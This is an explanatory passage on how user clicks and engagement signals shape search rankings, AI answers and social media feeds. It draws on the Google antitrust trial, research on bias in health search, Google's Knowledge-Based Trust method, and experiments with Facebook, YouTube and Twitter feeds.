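The loss from retraining was about 3% of the gap with Bing, and its margin of error includes zero. At the top of that margin, 0.230, the loss would be about 6% of the gap. On Nayak's scale, the gap was equivalent to nearly eight Wikipedias and the retraining loss to less than a quarter of one. Fox concluded that the other 97% of the gap did not come from user data, but acknowledged that he had only guesses about what caused it.

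Oard replied that the experiment left out much of what user data does. Google had chosen the six components for their expected effect on ordinary web links, so the test did not target spelling correction, indexing, image and video features or the arrangement of the whole page. Glue helps decide whether and where such features appear. Oard said Fox had never claimed that Google retrained Glue.

This omission matters because the IS score gives most of its weight to the top three positions. If maps and images fill those positions, the two links below them carry only 0.45 of the total weight of 2.28, or about 20%. A large change in the quality of those links would then have a small effect on the score.

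Oard also argued that the gap with Bing was smaller than it looked. Google had trained its ranking on IS scores and Bing had not. Raters saw both search engines' results in a mobile format, although the two engines were comparable on desktop computers, according to a Google document from 2020. In some comparisons, Google collected Bing's results without giving Bing the user's location, which put Bing at a disadvantage for local searches. If the gap was smaller, the same retraining effect would be a larger share of it.

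A frozen copy could not capture some benefits of user data. Instant Glue, for example, is useful because the world changes from hour to hour. Engineers also study user data to find weaknesses and think of improvements, and an experiment that only retrains existing components does not measure the value of those improvements. According to Oard, Fox's own results showed a substantial effect on rare queries, but the public version of the slides omits the figures.

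These objections give good reason to think 3% is too low, but they do not provide a better estimate. Both experts accepted that additional data brings diminishing returns. Nayak testified that Google stops adding data when the benefit no longer justifies the cost of processing it. Google still found 13 months of data worth using for Navboost. RankEmbed shows that a better model can also reduce the amount of data a search engine needs.

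The District Court sided with the plaintiffs on the main point. It repeated its 2024 finding that user data "directly improves" search quality at every stage of the process. It also found that the models trained on RankEmbed's data had contributed directly to Google's lead over its competitors, and noted that 13 months of Google's data was equivalent to more than 17 years of Bing's.

The finding is consistent with the poor results of click-trained models in the Baidu tests, because Google combines clicks with raters' scores and many other signals. However, search quality in this dispute mostly meant how satisfied people were with the results, and neither expert's figures measured how many of the top pages were accurate.

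### From search clicks to Gemini's answers

Google's Gemini models can search the web before they answer a question. Google chooses the pages with FastSearch, which, as the District Court explains, uses RankEmbed signals to produce a short ranked list of web results. FastSearch is faster than Google's full search because it retrieves fewer documents, but its results are of lower quality. Google trained RankEmbed partly on search users' clicks, so those clicks influence which pages Gemini receives.

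AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above some search results, draw on the main search engine's results, so Navboost can affect them too. Some evidence at the trial suggested that people click ordinary links less when these summaries appear, which could leave Google with fewer clicks to learn from.

The record contains less evidence that clicks train the language models themselves. Google considered using search data in Gemini's pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, but decided the benefit was not worth the cost. It does use "Search data" to train MAGIT, a model that helps write AI Overviews. The District Court pointed out that the plaintiffs never explained what kind of search data this was or how much it mattered.

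Clicks therefore help to choose the sources for Google's AI answers, but the trial did not settle whether they make those answers more accurate. Witnesses agreed that grounding reduces invented facts and gives a model access to recent information, but a ranking trained without clicks could provide these benefits too. Durrett, an expert witness on language models, said his opinion logically implied that a better search index would lead to better grounded answers. He gave no opinion on whether Google's AI products were better than its competitors'.

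The judge found no evidence that Google's AI answers were better because of its larger store of user data. On tests of factuality, the Gemini app had no distinct advantage over rival chatbots. This is weak evidence that clicks don't improve answers, because the chatbots also differ in their language models, training and sources. Google's click data could improve its choice of sources while some other difference cancels out the gain. A direct test would use the same language model and set of pages, train one ranking with clicks and another without, and check the answers against the evidence.

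Schechter, a Microsoft witness, testified that AI products treat search results as fact. FastSearch's short list of results may add to the risk of passing on a false claim. If the list includes the forum post about WD-40, the model has fewer other pages that might contradict the post.

### The order to share click data

The judge held that Google gained part of its data advantage through illegal contracts and ordered it to share some of the data with competitors. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), dated 5 December, requires Google to provide the user data behind Glue and RankEmbed at least twice. Google can charge only the marginal cost, roughly what it costs to collect and supply the data. It keeps its algorithms, ranking signals and trained models.

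The plaintiffs also accepted that Google does not have to hand over its raters' scores, and the judge removed page-quality scores from the order. Competitors will therefore learn what Google's users clicked without getting Google's ratings of usefulness or trustworthiness. A company that trained a ranking on these clicks would have to check accuracy in its own way.

The District Court rejected a request for the data that Google uses to train its AI models. It reasoned that competition among AI products was already strong and that the plaintiffs had not shown that this data gave Google better AI answers.

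AI companies can still qualify for the search data. According to MediaPost's *Google AI Created Unknowns In Judge's Search Remedies*, a qualified competitor must meet data-security standards, agree to regular audits, pose no risk to national security and show a plan to invest and compete in search or search advertising. A company that planned only to improve its chatbot's writing would not meet the last requirement. But the Final Judgment lets qualified companies use the data in AI products as well as in search engines.

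Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of product for ChatGPT, testified that click data would help the company build "the search piece" and that it needed no help with its language model. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Remedies Closing Argument* (2025) quotes him as saying that after five years it would be clear whether OpenAI could build its own search index that was good enough for its product.

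Google objected that a competitor could use the logs to train a language model to imitate Google's rankings. The logs record which results Google showed, so a rival could learn from Google's choices as well as from users' clicks. The judge thought Google overstated this danger. Allan, Google's expert, had studied whether the data could help competitors improve and had not claimed that they could match Google.

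Protecting privacy may make the data much less useful. A rare medical query from a small town can identify the person who typed it, even without a name. One safeguard, k-anonymity, requires each released record to be indistinguishable from those of at least k − 1 other people, so it tends to exclude unusual queries. When Google released search data in Europe under a separate law, its privacy filters removed 99% of the queries. Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search engine DuckDuckGo, said this made the dataset "kind of useless". Competitors especially wanted Google's data on rare queries, which are the hardest to release safely.

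### The appeals

Google appealed the whole ruling and asked to postpone data sharing in the meantime, as PC Gamer reported in *People use Google because they want to, not because they're forced to*. The Justice Department and most of the states also appealed, seeking stronger remedies, according to Verdict's *US government appeals remedy in Google search antitrust case*.

The remedies took effect on 3 February 2026. MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026) reports that by 22 May Google had not had to provide any data, because the licence terms, privacy safeguards and criteria for qualified competitors were still unsettled. In its appeal, Google asked the court to exclude AI companies such as OpenAI, arguing that their products did not exist during the period the case covered and that the companies were succeeding without its help. Perlman's *DC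 Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments* (2026) reports that the appeals court has scheduled oral arguments for January 2027.

A related dispute concerns syndication, in which Google sends a competitor live search results for queries from the competitor's users. The judge also ordered Google to offer this service, for up to 40% of a competitor's US queries in the first year and less after that. According to Koenig (2026), in *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*, the technical committee that helps oversee the order told the judge in November 2026 that AI companies could receive these results while Google blocked their use for grounding. Such a block would prevent an AI company from basing its answers on them. The judgment separately allows an AI company to train its own search engine on the shared click data.

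AI companies may get similar data sooner in Europe. In July 2026, the European Commission ordered Google to share search queries, rankings and click rates with rival search engines and AI companies, including OpenAI. Google has challenged the order in court and asked for interim relief. If the order stands, Google must start sharing the data by January 2027, according to Cybernews' *Google takes EU to court over data access*.

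## Medical questions: when the clicked answer is wrong

In the Google case, search quality mostly meant how satisfied people were with the results. Health questions allow a stricter test, because doctors can often say which answer is correct. Ryen White, a researcher at Microsoft, ran such a test for *Beliefs and Biases in Web Search* (2013). He combined a survey of searchers, human labels for search results and a large-scale analysis of logs from Bing, Microsoft's search engine.

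White studied yes-no questions such as "Can acid reflux cause back pain?" and took the answers physicians agreed on as correct. He had people label the pages that Bing returned and their captions, the previews shown with each link. The results strongly favoured one side, usually "yes", whatever the correct answer was.

Searchers also favoured positive information over negative, by more than the physicians' answers would justify. Around half of the answers they settled on were wrong. Random guessing would do about as well on yes-no questions, which suggests that searching did little to help them find the right answer.

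According to White's later patent application with Horvitz and Awadallah, *Compensating for Bias in Search Results* (2016), users also favour captions that mention something alarming, such as a heart attack or a stroke. Someone with mild chest pain may click such a link out of fear, without thinking that a heart attack is likely. If a ranking system counts such clicks as votes for the page, it will move frightening pages up for everyone with mild chest pain.

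### Did clicks cause the lean towards "yes"?

White's results show that clicks and rankings are biased in the same direction, but they don't show that clicks caused the ranking. There could be a feedback loop in which many searchers choose results that match popular beliefs, including myths, and a ranking algorithm that learns from their clicks then places such results higher. White and Horvitz raise this possibility in *Belief Dynamics and Biases in Web Search* but do not measure it. Rankings could also influence clicks, since users may click "yes" pages because the search engine offers more of them and puts them near the top.

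White and Hassan (2014), in *Content Bias in Online Health Search*, looked for causes inside the search engine. They examined its logs and long lists of its results, and compared the pages' claims about treatments with authoritative medical sources. They found a bias in the index, the collection of pages that the search engine can return, and found that particular ranking signals and query words supported this bias.

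According to the patent application, the wording of a query can have this effect. People usually ask whether acid reflux can cause back pain, and rarely whether the two are unrelated, so a ranking method may treat "Acid reflux can cause back pain" as a closer match than "Acid reflux cannot cause back pain". Everyday words such as "can" and "help" also tend to bring up less authoritative pages, because medical authorities are more likely to write "treat". The index may also contribute, because the web may contain many more pages in favour of a treatment than against it.

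Neither of these causes requires clicks. A search engine that didn't record clicks could still return mostly "yes" pages if most pages on the web said "yes" and most people asked in the affirmative. Clicks could make this bias worse. To find out by how much, a search company would have to train its ranking with and without click data and compare the accuracy of the top results.

The evidence about what clicks reflect is better. White and Horvitz recruited people online and asked them before, during and after a search how likely a treatment was to work. The participants strongly favoured results that agreed with what they already believed. They still did so when the researchers removed the search engine's bias by controlling how many results supported each answer and where they appeared. A click on a page that praises a treatment may therefore reflect a belief the user already held. Correcting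 clicks for position would not remove this effect.

### How biased results change decisions

A ranking that favours wrong answers does harm only if people believe them. *The Positive and Negative Influence of Search Results on People's Decisions* (Pogacar, Ghenai and colleagues, 2017) tested this with 60 university students and ten medical treatments, such as melatonin for jet lag and cinnamon for diabetes. The correct answers came from Cochrane Reviews, which bring together the clinical evidence on a treatment. Five of the treatments help and five do not.

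The students had to classify each treatment as helpful, unhelpful or inconclusive. They judged two of the ten treatments without any search results. For each of the other eight, they saw a page of ten results, which they could open and read. The researchers made either eight of the results correct or eight incorrect, and put the first correct one at rank 1 or rank 3. "Inconclusive" always counted as a wrong decision, but a decision counted as harmful only if it was the opposite of the truth. The researchers reasoned that an undecided person would look for more information before acting.

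| Search results shown | First correct result | Correct decisions | Harmful decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 43% | 20% |
| Eight of ten incorrect | Rank 3 | 23% | 41% |
| Eight of ten incorrect | Rank 1 | 23% | 35% |
| Eight of ten correct | Rank 3 | 59% | 13% |
| Eight of ten correct | Rank 1 | 70% | 6% |

Students who saw mostly incorrect results did worse than students who saw no results, even though each list contained two correct pages, one always in the top three. The mix of results had a large, statistically significant effect, while the position of the first correct result had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance.

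Among students who saw mostly incorrect results, those who said they knew the treatment well were right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. Students also opened more pages when they decided correctly (3.73 clicks on average) than when they made a harmful decision (3.02). Reading more may have helped, or careful students may both read more and decide better.

The lists resembled real ones. White and Hassan had found that, on average, 80.69% of a major search engine's top ten results for a query about a treatment reported that it helped. Another 12.29% were inconclusive, and only 7.01% reported that it did not help. But real search engines lean towards "helps" whether or not the treatment works, so their lean is towards the truth for some treatments and away from it for others. The figures that Pogacar and colleagues give for each treatment can be regrouped to show what this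 does to correct decisions:

| Truth | No search results | Most results favour the treatment | Most results go against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment helps | 48% | 73% | 37% |
| Treatment does not help | 38% | 10% | 56% |

The middle column is the closest to a real search engine. Results that favoured every treatment would have raised accuracy from 48% to 73% for the treatments that work, and cut it from 38% to 10% for those that don't. Across all ten treatments, the students would have been right about 42% of the time, compared with 43% without any search results. An overall accuracy figure would therefore hide the harm to people considering a treatment that doesn't work.

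The students were also reluctant to reject a treatment. When they had search results and the treatment did not work, they answered "inconclusive" 97 times out of 240 and "does not help" only 79 times. Pogacar and colleagues describe a similar difference in an earlier experiment by White. When he put all the results supporting the correct answer at the top, participants were right 74.9% of the time if that answer was "yes" and at most 63.1% if it was "no".

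The experiment exaggerates some dangers of real searching. The students only pretended to have a question, and they could not search again or ask a doctor. The set of pages was imperfect too. For some treatments, the researchers could not find eight pages reporting that the treatment didn't work, so they used pages that only listed side effects. Even so, anyone who looked could find the two correct results. A reader of an AI answer based on the same ten pages might never see them if the model followed the majority.

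### Treating a wrong page as worse than a useless one

Standard measures of search quality give an irrelevant page a value of zero, because it only wastes the reader's time. Pogacar and colleagues argued that an incorrect page should have a negative value, since it can undo the benefit of a correct one. Charles Clarke, a member of the team, later helped run the TREC health track, which applied this idea by scoring search systems on how well they ranked helpful pages above harmful ones.

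A simplified score shows the difference this makes. Give a helpful page 1 point, a useless page 0 and a harmful page −1, and divide each page's points by its rank. Suppose that two systems find the same three pages about WD-40 and arthritis:

- System A ranks them helpful, useless, harmful, and scores 1 + 0 − 1/3 = 0.67.
- System B ranks them harmful, useless, helpful, and scores −1 + 0 + 1/3 = −0.67.

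A measure of relevance alone would give both systems the same score, 1 + 0 + 1/3 = 1.33, because the harmful page is as much about WD-40 and arthritis as the helpful one. The real track used a more complex formula, but it also penalised mistakes like System B's.

Such a score requires someone to know the correct answer in advance. The track's organisers knew the answers to their test questions, but a search engine receives many questions that no doctor has answered for it, so it needs a way to estimate accuracy without a person checking each page.

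### Microsoft's proposals for favouring accurate pages

Horvitz and colleagues proposed in their patent application that a search engine could keep two ranking algorithms, one that gives more weight to popularity and one that gives more weight to what they call veracity. It could use the veracity algorithm for subjects with an accepted truth, such as health, and the popularity algorithm for politics or religion. It could also show users both lists, side by side or blended into one.

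Other methods would change the query. If a user typed "Can tea tree oil help athlete's foot?", the search engine could suggest "does" and "treat" instead of "can" and "help", or make the substitution without telling the user. It could also mark results that disagree with an authoritative source, such as a Cochrane Review for medicine or the manufacturer's service manual for car repairs.

Under one proposal, the search engine would examine the captions that users clicked, including any alarming words, to work out why they clicked. It would then adjust the click data before training its ranking on it. Adjusting for position doesn't correct for the effect of captions. In the earlier example of the hospital page and the forum post, the proposed correction could reduce the forum post's advantage if the developers knew which features made a false page attractive.

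A patent application describes what a company might build, so it is not evidence that Bing worked this way. Wording is also a weak test of truth, because a careful doctor may write that a cream "helps" and a fraudulent clinic can easily learn to write "treats". The inventors also allowed for choosing a ranking by individual preference instead of always putting accuracy first, since "searchers may want their beliefs to be validated, irrespective of factual correctness".

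### Scoring a website on its facts

Google researchers tried to estimate accuracy from the content of the pages. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, point out that links and browsing history mostly capture how popular a page is. They proposed to score a source by the probability that a fact it states is correct. A site with few facts loses nothing as long as those facts are right. The method works like this:

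1. Extract facts. Software reads each page and records simple statements with three parts, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA".
2. Look for misreadings. The model estimates how likely it is that the page really makes each statement, because the software often gets this wrong.
3. Compare sources. For each fact, the model works out which value is most likely to be true, giving more weight to sources that it considers accurate.
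4. Score the sources. A source's score is the average probability that its facts are true.
5. Repeat. The new scores change the weights in the third step, which change the scores again, and the model goes round until the numbers settle or it reaches a set number of rounds.

Suppose that the software extracts ten facts from a website about medicines. Eight of them agree with other good sources, and the model gives each a 0.95 probability of being true. The ninth is a disputed approval date, with a probability of 0.30. The tenth is an absurdly high dose, with a probability of 0.05. The site's score is then

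(8 × 0.95 + 0.30 + 0.05) ÷ 10 = 0.795.

If, according to the model, the software misread the dose and the site never stated it, the tenth fact should not count against the site. The average for the other nine facts is (8 × 0.95 + 0.30) ÷ 9 = 0.88.

This second step was the paper's main advance, since misreadings were far more common than errors on the pages themselves. In the paper's example, five programs extract Obama's nationality from eight pages. Four of the pages give the USA, two give Kenya and two give no nationality. Because some of the programs are unreliable, the USA and Kenya each get 12 extractions. But three of the programs mostly agree with one another, so the model gives them more weight and treats many of the Kenya extractions as misreadings.

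Dong and colleagues applied the method to 2.8 billion facts extracted from more than 2 billion pages. The model identified at least five correctly extracted facts with high confidence on only about 119 million of those pages, or roughly 6%. When a page has too few facts, the method can pool them with facts from other pages on the same site. A false page on a good website may then get a good score because of the other pages.

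The scores were almost unrelated to PageRank, Google's measure of a page's importance based on links. Fourteen of 15 popular gossip websites were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy. The researchers also took a random sample of 100 websites with accuracy scores above 0.9 and checked ten facts from each by hand. They judged 85 of the sites trustworthy. The other 15 failed because their facts were trivial, off topic or misread by the software, not because the sites made false statements. Only 20 of the 85 trustworthy sites had a PageRank score above 0.5.

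This is good evidence that the method can find accurate websites that few others link to. The evidence about low scores is weaker, because the researchers report no similar check of the sites that scored badly, apart from the gossip sites and an example from a question-and-answer forum. They also compared their scores with links rather than clicks, so the result doesn't show how well a click-based ranking would have done.

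Crediting sites for trivial facts is a bigger problem when the questions are medical. In one type of failure, most of the facts extracted from a site were trivial, such as a Hindi film site's statements that the films were in Hindi. A clinic's site could likewise score well by correctly giving its address, founding date and doctors' names, while lying about its cure for cancer. The method suits names, dates and numbers, but whether cinnamon helps diabetes depends on weighing clinical trials against one another, and a site that gets simple facts right may still get that wrong.

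### When many sources repeat the same error

The method relies on agreement between sources, and sources can agree because they repeat the same mistake. The mathematics makes this danger easy to see. The model assumes that a source with accuracy A gives the true value with probability A and spreads the remaining probability evenly over n false values. Each source that states a value therefore multiplies the odds in its favour, relative to a value that nobody states, by

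n × A ÷ (1 − A).

Suppose three forums give 1952 as the year a medicine was approved, and a hospital website gives 1955. Assume each forum has an accuracy of 0.6, the hospital has an accuracy of 0.9, and there are ten possible false values. Each forum contributes a factor of 10 × 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 15, and the hospital contributes 10 × 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 90. Together, the forums contribute 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375. The model's odds for 1952 over 1955 are therefore 3,375 to 90, which gives 1952 a probability of about 97%.

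That confidence makes sense only if the forums reached the same date independently. If two of them copied it from the third, 1952 has only one source. The comparison becomes 15 to 90, and the hospital's date is then more likely, with a probability of about 79%. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that some websites take their content from others. Methods for detecting copies existed, but scaling them to billions of sources was still an open problem.

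Removing copies would not remove every shared error, because people who have never read one another's posts can hold the same mistaken belief, especially about health. Repeating the calculation can make the problem worse. If the forums agree with one another on many false claims, the model may raise its estimate of their accuracy, which gives them more weight in the next round.

One reply is to start with sources that people have already checked. The researchers tried this by setting each source's initial accuracy according to how well its facts matched a set of labelled facts, many of them from Freebase, a large public database. The model's score for separating true facts from false ones rose from 0.439 to 0.693, where 1 is perfect. This may overstate the improvement, because the researchers also used those labels to judge the results. But it fits the idea that a good starting point can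 keep the model from defaulting to the majority view.

A stronger reply is to judge medical claims by evidence from outside the web pages, as White and Hassan did when they used Cochrane Reviews to decide whether treatments worked. However many websites repeat that antioxidants help female infertility, a review of the trials determines the verdict. The drawback is limited coverage, since White and Hassan's list had 249 treatments and one of their three possible verdicts was "inconclusive". Pogacar and colleagues avoided that problem by choosing ten treatments with clear answers, but people may ask a search engine about treatments that don't have them.

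## Social media feeds: Facebook, YouTube and Twitter

Social media platforms mostly rank each post by what they predict the user will do with it. They can't rank posts by how well they answer a question, as a search engine can, because people who open a social media app usually don't have one.

### How an engagement score works

For each post, the platform predicts how likely the user is to take certain actions, multiplies each probability by a weight, and adds up the results. With three actions, the formula is

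score = (click weight × P(click)) + (reply weight × P(reply)) + (share weight × P(share)).

Social media feeds can use more than clicks to rank posts. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking relied on predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023).

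The probabilities come from records of past behaviour, but the company has to choose the weights. Changing them can reverse the order of two posts. Suppose a hospital posts "WD-40 does not treat arthritis" and a user posts "WD-40 fixed my knees". The table gives invented predictions for one reader.

| | Click | Reply | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's post | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| User's post | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
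| Old weight | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| New weight | 1 | 5 | 2 |

With the old weights, the hospital's post scores 0.20 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.25 and the user's post scores 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.19. When the company raises the weight of a reply from 1 to 5, the scores become 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.29 and 0.10 + 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.39. The user's false post now ranks first, although neither the posts nor the reader has changed. It ranks first whenever a reply counts for more than 2.5 clicks.

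According to CBS News, Facebook users who commented on a post to complain about it did not know that the ranking counted even critical comments as meaningful engagement and showed them more of the same.

A platform could lower the ranking scores of posts that are probably false, but it would have to estimate how likely a post is to be false from something other than clicks, replies and shares.

### YouTube's changes of metric

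YouTube has changed its main measure of success more than once because each measure rewarded something the company did not want. At first it ranked videos by popularity on a single "Trending" page. It then built a system to predict what each viewer wanted to watch, using clicks as an important signal. According to YouTube's account of its recommendation system, the company had learned by 2011 that people often click a video without really watching it. A tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights might click a promising title and find someone in a bedroom talking about the match.

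In 2012, YouTube added watch time to its ranking. Suppose 1,000 people click the bedroom video and leave after ten seconds, while 300 people click the real highlights and watch for 20 minutes. The bedroom video gets more clicks, but its total watch time is less than 3 hours, compared with 100 hours for the highlights. Views across YouTube fell by 20% immediately after the change, and the company accepted the loss because it thought viewers were getting more value.

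YouTube could not tell from watch time whether viewers were glad they had watched. Someone might, for example, stay up late watching random videos instead of learning a language. So YouTube began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and it counts time as "valued watchtime" only if the viewer gives the video four or five stars. Few people answer these surveys, so the company trained a model to predict how everyone else would answer. It checks the predictions against some real answers that it keeps out of the training data.

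The surveys are a better measure of what viewers value, but YouTube acknowledges that someone may be very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat. It therefore uses a separate signal for news and information. Human evaluators assess the quality of videos and the reputation of the speakers, with help from experts such as doctors on health topics. YouTube then trains models to apply similar judgements to all its videos. It promotes videos with high scores for authority and demotes "borderline" videos, such as those claiming that "orange juice can cure cancer".

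When YouTube began these demotions in 2019, US watch time fell by 70% for borderline videos recommended from channels the viewer did not subscribe to. YouTube reported this figure itself and decided which videos counted as borderline. The effect is still large, and it came from a signal that isn't based on viewers' behaviour.

Demoting videos does not always reduce engagement. YouTube says that watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months when it demoted tabloid-style videos, and that flat-earth videos get far fewer views on average than videos that say the Earth is round. If YouTube is right, engagement and accuracy conflict less often than critics suppose. But a small group of viewers may find flat-earth videos satisfying even if average views are low, and a personalised system would recommend the videos to those people.

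YouTube's current advice to video makers lists three groups of signals: whether people choose a video (appeal), whether they keep watching (engagement) and whether they enjoy it (satisfaction).

### Facebook's 2018 change of weights

In January 2018, Facebook announced that it would rank its News Feed by "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) to encourage contact between friends and family. The company gave points to different actions, much as in the formula above.

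In 2018, Facebook's ranking system gave a like one point, according to CBS News. The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* reports that since 2017 Facebook had counted an emoji reaction, such as "love", "sad" or "angry", as five times as valuable as a like. Facebook reasoned that a reaction showed a greater emotional impact, according to Nieman Lab (2021). A reader who pressed "angry" on a false claim would therefore add five times as many points to it as a reader who liked a correction would add to the correction.

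To help set its weights, Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive, according to a CNN story carried by KVIA. People cared more about who was interacting with them than about the type of interaction, and Facebook adjusted the weights for relationships accordingly. But the questions were about personal contact, so the answers could not have shown which posts were true.

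Publishers soon noticed the effect. The Wall Street Journal (2021) obtained internal documents quoting an email to Facebook from Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed. He pointed to the success of a post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Many commenters were criticising BuzzFeed or arguing with one another about race. Peretti blamed the new ranking for BuzzFeed's trouble reaching people with its news videos and its articles on self-care and animals.

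Facebook's own staff had similar concerns about accuracy. In one internal memo, they warned that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent" among reshared posts, according to the Journal's reporting, as quoted by the trade body News Media Alliance. In an undated internal post, a Facebook team proposed removing a model called "Downstream Share MSI" from the ranking of all posts. Judging by its name, the model estimated the interactions a post would get as people reshared it. Facebook had already stopped using it for posts about civic issues and health, but the software that identified civic posts missed many of them in countries at risk of unrest. The team gave this as one reason for the wider removal and also cited "proven effects on misinformation".

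These documents are good evidence that staff believed the ranking was spreading false posts and had some data to support this, but weaker evidence of the size of the problem. The post gives no figures, and a colleague asked whether there was any data from at-risk countries, since the evidence on reshares seemed to cover only the US. Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, said its ranking changes were not to blame for the world's divisions, which had been growing for decades. That is a reasonable reply about polarization, but it doesn't address the staff's point about misinformation.

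A later experiment supports part of what the staff suspected. In a study of 23,000 people, researchers working with Meta, Facebook's parent company, removed all reshared posts from the feeds of a random group of users for three months around the 2020 US election. Those users saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and they clicked and reacted less, according to Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023). The researchers detected no effect on beliefs or opinions. Resharing evidently brought people untrustworthy news along with a lot of other political news, so removing reshared posts was an imprecise way to improve accuracy.

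### The Twitter audit

Milli and colleagues tested Twitter's ranking from outside the company. They published their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data, then recruited 806 US users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each user. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Comparing the two lists separates the effect of the ranking from the effect of the user's choice of accounts.

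Participants then saw the tweets from both lists in random order. For each tweet, they judged which emotions the author expressed, described how it made them feel, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If the tweet was political, they also said whether it expressed hostility towards the other side.

The table shows how the engagement list differed from the chronological one in standard deviations, which measure how widely the ratings varied in the chronological list.

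| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Political tweets in the engagement list were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's opponents or allies, each by 0.24 standard deviations. After reading them, people felt worse about the opposing side and slightly better about their own. The results were similar when GPT-4, rather than the readers, labeled the tweets.

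The researchers had expected the engagement list to make people happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because companies test whether their rankings bring users back. Readers did feel happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious.

The last row of the table is the most relevant to using clicks as feedback. Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement ranking. Yet participants wanted the engagement ranking's political tweets less than those in the chronological list, and its tweets overall only slightly more. So what people do with a post can differ from what they say they want, at least for politics.

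Milli and colleagues also tested ranking by what people say they want, using the roughly 20 tweets they had for each person. They gave a tweet 1 point if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the top ten. The new list was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's. But almost all of the reduction in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. Ranking by stated preference could thus reinforce the views users already hold.

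The small pool of tweets may have caused some of this. Engagement ranking had picked about half of the pool, and users might have welcomed polite tweets from opponents if the pool had contained any. The researchers also tried breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility, which greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more of their own side.

The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the audit captured only what they would have seen at one moment. No one checked whether the tweets were true, and a tweet's accuracy can't be judged from its tone. The audit is therefore evidence about what people like, not about misinformation.

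### Chronological feeds in the 2020 election

The largest test of removing engagement ranking from feeds is *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023). Working with Meta during the 2020 election, the researchers switched a group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds. On both platforms, these users saw more content from untrustworthy sources, the opposite of what we would expect if engagement ranking spreads false posts. They also saw more political content on both platforms and, on Facebook, less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends. They spent much less time on the platforms, but the switch had no detectable effect on polarization or political attitudes.

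The share of untrustworthy content in the Facebook feed was 40.9% lower with Facebook's usual ranking than with chronological order. The measure was rough because it counted every post by a user with two or more reports as untrustworthy, regardless of its content.

Facebook's ranking combined an engagement score with measures against misinformation, and a chronological feed removes both. The experiment can't separate their effects, so this result doesn't show that engagement signals favour accurate posts.

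The package also changed during the experiment, which ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes around the election to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. The paper by Guess and colleagues did not report these changes. Using another dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the share of news views on Facebook that went to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after the election. They concluded that the emergency changes could account for a considerable part of the difference between the feeds.

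For a rough estimate of the emergency changes' effect, suppose the untrustworthy share of the chronological feed is 100, so that the share with Facebook's ranking is 59.1. If the changes cut that share by 24% throughout the experiment, it would have been 59.1 ÷ 0.76 = 78 without them. Facebook's usual ranking would still have shown less untrustworthy content than chronological order, but 22% less instead of 40.9% less. The difference would disappear only if the changes had cut the share by at least 40.9%.

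The true effect could be smaller, because the changes probably did not cover the whole experiment, or larger, because a surge of false claims about the election may have hidden part of the fall. The two teams also defined "untrustworthy" differently, since Bagchi and colleagues rated news outlets rather than users.

Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that the results might have been different if they had compared Facebook's usual feed with another ranking system. That caveat concerns the alternative feed, and readers could not learn from it that the usual feed itself changed. The dispute continued in an exchange with Sandra González-Bailón and David Lazer, who led a companion study. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* argues that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the emergency measures, which leaves basic questions about the data.

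Bagchi and colleagues argue that ranking can reduce misinformation when a company chooses to use it that way, and that Facebook later withdrew the measures that did this. Some employees said Facebook withdrew them for the sake of growth. The paper does not conclude that ranking is harmless or that chronological feeds are better.

The effects of ranking depend heavily on the platform. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on X, formerly Twitter, conducted without the company's involvement. Users were randomly assigned to the ranked feed or the chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023, and the main sample had 4,965 people. Posts from news organisations made up 26.7% of the chronological feeds but only 11.3% of the ranked ones, where political activists and entertainment accounts had a larger share. The researchers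 did not report how accurate the posts were, and news outlets can be wrong, but a feed with fewer news reports and more posts from activists seems unlikely to inform users better.

People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one adopted more conservative views on some issues, but switching the other way had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this is because people had followed conservative activists whom the ranked feed showed them, and kept seeing those activists' posts after switching to the chronological feed.

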